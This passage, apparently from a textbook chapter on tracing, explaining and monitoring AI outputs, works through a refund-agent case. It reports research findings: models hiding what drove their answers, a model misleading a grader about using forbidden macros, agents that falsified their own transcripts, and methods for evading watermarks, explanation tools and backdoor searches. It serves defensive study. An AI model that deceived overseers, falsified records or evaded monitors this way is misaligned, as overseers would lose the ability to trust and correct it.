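OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. The institute publishes the training data for its OLMo models, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of it for every answer would take far too long, so *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an index built in advance. The index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so passages can be looked up like words in a dictionary.

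The software finds the longest match starting at a given word of the output by looking up where the output from that word onward would fall in this order. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup is enough. The software repeats this for every position in parallel and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the matches made of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of output, and fetches up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

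Exact matching is fast and easy to check, but it does not show that the matching text caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Suppose the refund agent told a customer that kitchen goods are returnable "within 90 days of delivery". A search of the training data would probably find that phrase on many shops' websites, but the trace shows that the agent got it from revision 7 of the retailer's own policy.

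OLMoTrace also misses sources that the model reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code after renaming the variables. Each new name breaks a match in two, and the short fragments that remain occur in many unrelated programs. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranks.

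#### Estimating influence

Influence methods estimate how the output would have changed if a training example had been absent. The direct way is to remove the example, retrain and compare. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 examples on a small model. Random variation in training can outweigh the effect of one example, so the experiment used 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on the full dataset and 50 models with one example removed from each. That took 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs, on a dataset of only 1,024 text sequences.

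For a large model, researchers therefore estimate the effect from the finished weights. The influence of a training example $z$ on an output $z'$ is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability, and $\nabla L$ is its gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $z$ also made $z'$ more likely. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, and its inverse corrects for the fact that the loss rises faster for some changes to the weights than for others. Nobody can invert $H$ for a model with billions of weights, so every practical method approximates the inverse. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss reached a minimum, which rarely happens with language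 models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether influence estimates find the right data. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a grammatical construction or a fact. Where the full model succeeded and the reduced one failed, the removed sentences must have mattered. They then checked what share of the ten examples ranked "most influential" came from the removed set. It reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 35% for facts. With the model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connected, such as Paris without France.

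Part of the difficulty may be that some correct answers don't come from any particular document. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the tested facts. After the researchers removed the sentences linking each pair, and many that mentioned only one of the two, the retrained model still got about 400 of them right. The filter probably missed some relevant sentences, but a model can also guess a birthplace from a surname or nationality.

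*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by teaching a model invented facts that it could not have learned elsewhere, and varied how many documents stated each fact. A method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. EK-FAC, which takes more compute, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's recovery to almost nothing. These results are discouraging for anyone investigating poisoning, because an attacker has good reason to plant the same claim in many documents. BM25, an old search formula that ranks documents by the unusual words they share with a query, did well throughout, although the distinctive names in the invented facts made their sources easier to find this way.

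Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual loss function. Its gradient for each token contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the correct token. Once the model predicts a fact with 99% confidence, only 1% of the signal remains, and it is lost in noise when averaged over the whole document. Removing the factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

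Influence estimates may improve quickly, but they are not yet good enough to justify deleting a dataset or blaming its author. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites three studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers reweighted or removed the data. All the methods in this section need the training data, and influence estimates also need the model's weights, so the retailer's supplier could run them but the retailer could not.

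### Marking outputs

An output can also carry information about its origin. For example, if the customer with the cracked kettle attaches a photograph, the retailer may want to know whether an image generator made it.

Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, work much like model signing. A camera or editing program writes a manifest with a hash of the image, the tool that made it and the edits so far, then signs it. If someone alters the image without updating the manifest, the hash no longer matches. The manifest is easy to lose, because screenshots do not carry it over and many websites strip it when users upload a file, so its absence is no reason to suspect a photograph. A valid signature also does not prove that a photograph is honest, since someone can photograph a picture on a screen and the camera will sign the result.

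Plain text loses its manifest when someone copies and pastes it. A statistical watermark instead hides a pattern in the choice of words. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly before the model picks one. The lists change at every step, so a reader doesn't notice the pattern. A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

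Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, of which $g$ are green, and each list contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. Without a watermark, about $\gamma T$ tokens should be green by luck. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

For a text of 200 tokens with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 130 green tokens,

$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{30}{7.07} \approx 4.2$$

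Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score this high. Short texts are much harder to judge. A 50-token reply with 65% green tokens has a $z$ of about 2.1, which unmarked text exceeds nearly 2% of the time. The refund agent's messages to customers would often be that short.

Replacing a word weakens the mark because the new word may not be green and because it changes the lists for the tokens after it. If each list depends on one preceding token, replacing every fifth token disturbs two positions in five. The expected green count falls from 130 to 118 and $z$ to about 2.5. If each list depends on four preceding tokens, the same edits disturb every position and $z$ falls to around zero. The shorter context tends to make the text worse, according to *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), so designers can't simply choose it. Translating a text into another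 language and back has a similar effect to replacing words.

In tests, paraphrasing makes watermarks much harder to detect, though the effect varies by method. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) had a second language model rewrite watermarked text. Detection fell to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another, while the detector wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked paraphrases. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which trains the watermark into models that anyone can download, reported higher figures against a paraphrasing program. A marked text outscored an unmarked one 87% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It is easier to score highly on that measure than on a detection rate at a fixed threshold, so the two results are not directly comparable.

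Detectors can also look for traces that the overall count hides. If someone pastes the 200 marked tokens into an unmarked text of 1,800 tokens, the total $z$ drops to 1.3. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) notes that the standard score ignores where the green tokens are, and proposes scanning the text with a moving window to pick up patterns that survive repeated paraphrasing.

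Watermarks are most useful when nobody is trying to remove them, such as when a developer wants to keep its own model's output out of its next training set. They are weak evidence against someone determined to cheat, and a missing watermark proves nothing because many models never had one.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If the retailer doubts that its supplier used the model named in the trace, it could resend the recorded input and compare the answers. But rounding in the arithmetic can make the same model give different answers, even at temperature zero.

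In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

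The same request can give different results on different runs because servers process requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds up numbers in a different order for different batch sizes to keep the graphics chip fully occupied. The variation was usually attributed to the chip doing many calculations at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed that this explanation was mostly wrong by repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and getting exactly the same result each time.

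The order matters because rounding can remove small numbers. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations where this matters (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention), and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first fixed version and 42 seconds after some improvement, about 60% longer than the standard. The company had made little effort to optimise the code, so the gap could shrink. A different chip or software version may still change the result, so a supplier that wants old answers to stay reproducible has to preserve the chips and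 software as well as the weights.

If outputs could be reproduced exactly, an auditor could rerun the logged request on the declared model and compare the texts. Even without exact reproduction, an auditor who has the weights can check an answer produced at temperature zero by feeding the recorded answer back into the model one token at a time. The auditor checks whether each recorded token had the highest score, or one so close that rounding could explain the choice. An early difference cannot spread, because each step starts from the recorded text. A long answer from a different model should fail at some token, but a short one, or one from a slightly altered copy of the declared model, might pass. At higher temperatures, the auditor would also need the random numbers that the supplier's software drew. The retailer has neither those random numbers nor the weights, so it would need the supplier's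 cooperation or an auditor to whom the supplier grants access.

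## Explaining why a model gave an output

An exact rerun would show the retailer only that the same input leads the same model to request the £40 payment again. An investigator who asks why it did so may want to know which inputs mattered, what the model computed from them, or what reasons appear in its written output. Each question needs different tools, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. In a survey by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, only 42% of European respondents were confident that they could explain a serious AI failure.

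### Which inputs mattered

Suppose the retailer also runs a small fraud model that scores refund claims from 0 to 100. It uses two features, the age of the account and the number of claims this month, and gives these invented scores:

| | Few claims | Many claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established account | 10 | 40 |
| New account | 30 | 90 |

A customer with neither a new account nor many claims scores 10, and a customer with both scores 90. The new account's share of the 80-point difference depends on which factor is counted first. The new account adds 20 points if it is counted first (10 to 30) and 50 if it is counted after the claims (40 to 90).

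The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had earned them jointly, and Lundberg and Lee popularised it in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. Here it gives

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(30-10)+(90-40)\big] = 35, \qquad \phi_{\text{claims}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(40-10)+(90-30)\big] = 45$$

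and the two values add up to the 80 points. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, where $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. A set of twenty features has more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

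Shapley values depend on the baseline used to calculate $v(S)$. The model cannot score a customer without an account age, so the software gives each "absent" feature a value from the baseline. The calculation above used an established account with few claims. The retailer could instead use a new account with few claims, perhaps because most of the claims it reviews come from new customers. The starting score is then 30, the new account gets no points and the many claims get all 60. Both results are correct Shapley values for the same customer and model, so a retailer could hide how heavily it penalises new customers by publishing the second.

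Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose almost everyone who makes many claims has a new account, because fraudsters keep opening new ones. The calculation still uses the model's score for an established account with many claims. That score is 40, but it is close to a guess because the training data included hardly any such customers. If the model gave 70 instead, the new account's share would drop from 35 to 20 and the claims' share would rise to 60, even though hardly any real customer's score would change.

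Someone can deliberately build a model that misleads explanation software. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with models that discriminated by race on real records. Each model contained a detector that recognised the artificial records explanation software creates, and the model scored those records by a harmless feature. The software often reported the harmless feature as the important one. This trick is harder if the software replaces missing features only with realistic values, but then a feature that the model ignores can be reported as important because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

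For the refund agent, the features worth testing are passages of text. One test is to rerun Monday's requests without revision 7 of the returns policy, the forged one. If the agent paid in 97 of 100 runs with the forged policy and in 2 of 100 without it, that would be about as clear as this kind of evidence gets that the forgery caused the payments.

Removing one passage at a time can still mislead. If the intruder had planted the 90-day rule in two documents, removing either one would leave the other in place, the agent would still pay 97 times, and neither document would appear to have had any effect. The Shapley value avoids this error by averaging each document's effect over the orders in which the two could be added. Each document gets $\tfrac{1}{2}[(97-2)+(97-97)] = 47.5$ points, because adding it first raises the payments from 2 to 97 and adding it second changes nothing. Testing combinations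 takes more runs, but the retailer can do it without the model's weights.

### What the model computed

Rerunning a model with altered inputs treats it as a black box. Anyone who has the weights can also record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. To build one for prompt injection, engineers would collect texts with and without hidden instructions, label them, and record the activation $h$ at one layer for each text. They would then fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

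$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for texts with an injection and close to 0 for the rest. A probe is cheap to run, but it finds only what someone thought to label. A high score also shows only that the information is present in the activation. The model may not use it. To find out, researchers push the activation in the direction of $w$ or away from it, which they call steering, and see whether the output changes.

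Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ without labelled examples. They approximate each activation $h$ as a weighted sum of a few directions, $h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$, where most of the weights $a_i$ are zero. Researchers name a direction, for example "refund deadlines", by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these sparse features can have unpredictable gaps and are sometimes hard to name. It may be possible to skip the dictionary and use the model's own neurons as detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally picked out harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled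 examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic translate activations into sentences instead. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ of the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ small. The idea is that if the activation can be rebuilt from the description, the description must contain much of the same information. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

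In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's result. The researchers gave it a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492, and it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translated activations suggested that the model had computed 491 before the tool replied. A second technique, which estimates how strongly internal features influence an answer, supported this. The retailer's refund agent could ignore a delivery date in the same way, and its trace would show only that the lookup had returned the right date.

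In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. The translations kept referring to the user's supposed native language, and this led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a harder test. Auditing agents had to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. With translated activations, and without the training data, they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

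The translations also contain many false statements. For a couplet about a rabbit, one translation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training, which isn't surprising, since training rewards good reconstruction and does not check whether the text is true. Investigators can check claims about the input against the input itself, but they can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other methods. In one test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a translation, turned the edited text back into an activation and steered the model with the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

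Compute also limits the method, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, translating one activation for every token of a 5,000-token refund trace would produce 1.5 million tokens. The result would describe the model's state at one layer, but not the steps that led to it. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a related tool for describing those steps, but it is at an early stage.

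Work of this kind has become a priority at Anthropic. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their work without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning. Another reason is that the company has had real incidents to investigate, and those investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted.

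Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the error rates above. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress.

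### What reasons the model stated

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This is the most convenient evidence for an investigator because it is in plain language and may already be in the trace. To test whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer, researchers usually add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

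In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention what had influenced their answers. They biased multiple-choice questions, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)", or by having the user suggest a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

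Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) showed that the problem also occurs without planted hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They then counted the pairs where a model consistently gave the same answer to both, with plausible reasoning each time. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, and the arguments for it look like rationalisation. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Low rates like the one for Claude gave some grounds for optimism at the time. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in reading models' reasoning, but warned that the method missed some misbehaviour and that changes in training could ruin it.

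Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but almost always gave an even one when the line was present, and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the translated activation to describe even numbers as penalised, and steered the model accordingly, odd answers became much more common, so the reward information did influence the output. This was a toy test, though. The model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and a reply such as "42" leaves little room for an explanation.

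In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a small reusable piece of code) although its instructions forbade them, then added a line to its program stating that it had not. A translation of the model's activations referred to a grader and presented the added line as a way to mislead that grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the visible output.

Tests of whether a model recognises that it is being tested give similar results. In simulations where Claude could do something destructive while coding, Anthropic found signs in the activations that the model had recognised the test 16% of the time, though it never wrote this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users, so the tool was not finding test awareness everywhere.

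OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigated the source of the problem by measuring how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what their reasoning contains. Better pretraining improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text from other models could both increase the second. Neither ability is a perfect proxy for how much a reader can learn from a chain of thought, but together the results led the researchers to expect that chains of thought will become a weaker guide as models grow more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in December, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats visible reasoning as a weakening basis for oversight.

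Investigators may have little besides transcripts to work with. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. METR could not rule out more skilful falsifications that it had failed to detect. Its staff also could not question the main model involved, because it was no longer available. Henry also notes that METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "activation".

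A log that the agent cannot write to would prevent it from altering the record afterwards, but would not help if the reasoning was misleading from the start.

### What an explanation can settle after an incident

The refund case shows how far each kind of evidence goes.

| What the retailer wants to know | Evidence | Who can gather it | How far it goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the forged policy cause the payments? | Reruns with and without it | Retailer | Often a firm answer |
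| Did the model ignore the delivery date? | Probes, sparse features, translated activations | Supplier | A hypothesis, which steering can test |
| Why did the model say it paid? | Written reasoning | Whoever logged it | A lead to follow up |
| Does the model have a backdoor? | Trigger searches, comparison with earlier weights | Mostly the supplier | May find one, cannot rule one out |

The retailer can often find an injected or forged document because only a few passages, perhaps a dozen, reached the model. The trace holds all of them, so the retailer can remove each in turn and rerun the model to see whether the output changes. This doesn't require understanding how the model works, but it fails when the trace is incomplete or the supplier has withdrawn the model.

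Someone searching for a backdoor has no such list. The trigger could be any phrase, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token phrases. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take roughly ten billion years. Real triggers may be easier to hit, since a backdoor often responds to variations on a phrase, but the retailer can't assume the attacker was careless enough to allow that.

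Examining a model's weights helps if an auditor can compare them with those of an earlier version. Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to have backdoors and other hidden behaviours, comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The differences helped an auditor find what the extra training had added. This method requires a clean original, which may not exist if someone poisoned the first round of training.

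Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no one who can only query it could feasibly find an input on which it differs from the clean version. For some simple kinds of model, even full access to the weights does not help. The second result does not cover large language models, but it rules out any general promise that inspection will find every backdoor. When a supplier reports that it found none, it is useful to ask which triggers and behaviours it looked for.

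### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Her main argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Every such explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

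Rudin denied that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the data consists of meaningful, structured features. In her best-known example, three rules based on age, sex and number of earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

The retailer's fraud model supports her point. It has two features and four scores, so the table is a complete explanation. It shows a customer that a new account counts 20 points against them if they have few claims and 50 if they have many. The table shows both numbers whatever baseline is chosen, whereas the Shapley values compress it and lose information.

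Her argument is much weaker for text. No short list of rules can handle a rambling complaint about a cracked kettle as well as a language model does, and a list of ten thousand rules would not be interpretable. Publishing the rules also helps fraudsters, who can stop one claim short of the threshold. An imperfect explanation can still be useful to an investigator who treats it as a hypothesis and tests it, but that does little to help a customer who gets only the explanation.

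A better design for the refund agent splits the task. The language model extracts the order number and the reason for the return from the complaint. Ordinary code then looks up the delivery date, applies the 30-day limit and decides whether to pay. The model can still misread a complaint, but a person can check the extracted facts against the text in seconds, and the forged policy would have had no effect on a limit written in code. The agent could no longer make sensible exceptions on its own, but this is probably a worthwhile tradeoff for decisions about money.

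### The right to explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or a similarly significant effect on them, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 86*.

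If the retailer used AI to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, a rejected applicant might qualify for an explanation. The retailer would have to say, for instance, that software had ranked the applications, that a manager had read only the top twenty, and that the lack of a forklift licence had counted most against this one. The article's wording does not require an account of the model's activations. But the retailer would need to know that the missing licence really was the main factor, and attribution software could give a different answer with a different baseline.

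The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide one. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, therefore takes priority where it gives a right to an explanation of an automated decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR right in the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract by an Austrian company after an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. One way to meet this requirement is to show how far different data would have changed the result. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, calls in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for explanations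 under Article 86 to meet a similar standard and enable people to challenge the decision.

The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to explanation among the AI Act's remedies, in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed. The postponement may not apply to that right, so an organisation that already uses AI in hiring or lending should get legal advice before assuming that it can wait until December 2027.

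## Monitoring deployed models for attack and misbehaviour

Traces and explanations help the retailer only after somebody has noticed that refunds are going wrong. A monitor, which can be software or a person, watches the running system and raises an alert when it notices a problem. It has to look for both attackers and misbehaviour by the model, which can be hard to tell apart. A £40 payment looks the same in the log whether an injected instruction caused it or the model misread a date.

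### What a monitor can watch

The text that goes into and comes out of the model is the easiest thing to monitor. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained on labelled examples, scores each text, and the software blocks or flags anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks or flags more messages from innocent customers. For the refund agent, the input classifier should check retrieved documents and tool results as well as customers' messages. An output classifier might block a reply that contains another customer's address.

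Anthropic runs classifiers on its generally released models in real time to block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested an earlier set on 10,000 synthetic attempts to get past a Claude model's safety training. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and cost about 24% more to run.

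A classifier of this kind would probably have passed the forged returns policy, because "kitchen goods may be returned within 90 days" looks like a normal returns policy. But a tool-call rule, which is ordinary code that checks each request from the model before the tool runs, would have alerted the retailer at the first wrong payment if it had included the 30-day limit.

Rules catch only what someone thought to forbid, and a series of permitted actions can still do harm. For example, thirty new accounts might each claim a £40 refund and have the money sent to the same card. OpenAI says most controls judge one action at a time, which is no longer enough to tell where a sequence is heading when agents work for hours or days. The monitor may also have to compare separate sessions. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security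 advisory firm IANS, recommends collecting the logs of all agent runs in one place, since repeated probing or shared credentials may look suspicious only when someone views the runs together.

A company that holds the weights can also monitor the model's internal activity by running probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, while the model is working. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. A probe on a list of 8,000 numbers adds about 8,000 multiplications per token, whereas a large model performs tens of billions. Probes can also detect things that a model never writes down, which is useful now that written reasoning is becoming less informative.

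Suppliers also worry that a customer may be copying the model. A customer can do this without breaking in, by sending a great many questions, recording the answers and training another model on them. Warning signs include very high volume, questions that cover a subject more systematically than an ordinary user would, and groups of accounts that send nearly identical prompts or share payment details.

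In 2019, Juuti and colleagues proposed PRADA, a statistical test for detecting attempts to copy a model. It measures how far each new query is from the same customer's earlier ones. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary queries, but not for artificial queries designed to map a model's behaviour. A copier can evade any test that checks each account separately by spreading the queries over many accounts. Very small models are almost impossible to protect by monitoring queries. For example, the retailer's fraud model has only four possible scores, so anyone who could see its output could copy it with four queries.

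### Measuring a shift in the data

The inputs can also change without an attacker. Customers return different goods after Christmas and a price rise changes the size of claims, so a model or rule that worked in spring may do worse by winter. Engineers call this drift. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people whose data they used to build a credit score.

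To calculate it, the retailer sorts requests into bins and compares each bin's share in a baseline period, $e_i$, with its share now, $a_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Both factors are positive if a bin has grown and negative if it has shrunk, so their product is positive and every change adds to the total.

Suppose that last quarter 50% of refund requests were for orders under £25, 30% for orders of £25 to £75 and 20% for larger orders. This week the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Then

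$$\text{PSI} = (0.3-0.5)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} + (0.3-0.3)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + (0.4-0.2)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.102 + 0 + 0.139 \approx 0.24$$

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. Here the share of expensive claims has doubled, yet the PSI still counts as only a moderate change, so the retailer shouldn't treat 0.25 as a safety limit.

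A small sample can also raise the PSI by chance. When the baseline is large and nothing has changed, the average PSI for $B$ bins and $n$ new requests is about $(B-1)/n$. With three bins, that is 0.1 for 20 requests but only 0.001 for 2,000. An empty bin makes the logarithm infinite, so software usually adds a small amount to each share.

The PSI would not have caught the wrong refunds that Monday. At 20,000 requests a week, forty payments are about 1.4% of a day's requests. Even if all forty had moved from the cheapest bin to the most expensive, the PSI would have been about 0.001. The PSI is suited to detecting slow changes across the whole customer base. To catch a few bad payments, the retailer needs to count a specific event that should almost never happen, such as a refund on an order older than 30 days.

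### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags legitimate sessions. Suppose ten of a million sessions are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions. A second detector is then added to check only the flagged sessions, with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Sessions | Flagged by the first detector | Still flagged by the second |
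| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Innocent sessions | 999,990 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | | 0.9% | 47% |

The share in the last row is the detector's precision. For a fraction $\pi$ of sessions that are attacks, sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more for precision than the sensitivity does. Raising the first detector's sensitivity from 95% to 100% would barely change its precision, while cutting its false alarms by a factor of ten would raise precision to nearly 9%.

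A rate of ten in a million is plausible for serious misbehaviour too. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's own monitoring found the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 100 in a million outputs (0.01%) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than two in a million (0.0002%).

The 47% figure depends on the two detectors making independent errors, so that an innocent session flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent session to be flagged by the second. In practice it usually is more likely, because both detectors often read the same text and may have similar training data. A customer who complains that "your website told me to ignore the previous instructions" could easily set off both. If the second detector wrongly confirmed 30% of the first one's false alarms, 300 innocent sessions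 would remain alongside the nine attacks, and precision would be about 3%. A second stage helps most when it uses different evidence, such as the account's payment history.

A second stage cannot catch an attack that the first one missed. An attacker who finds wording that gets past the first detector can keep using it, so the detector's sensitivity to future attacks may be much lower than its measured sensitivity to past ones.

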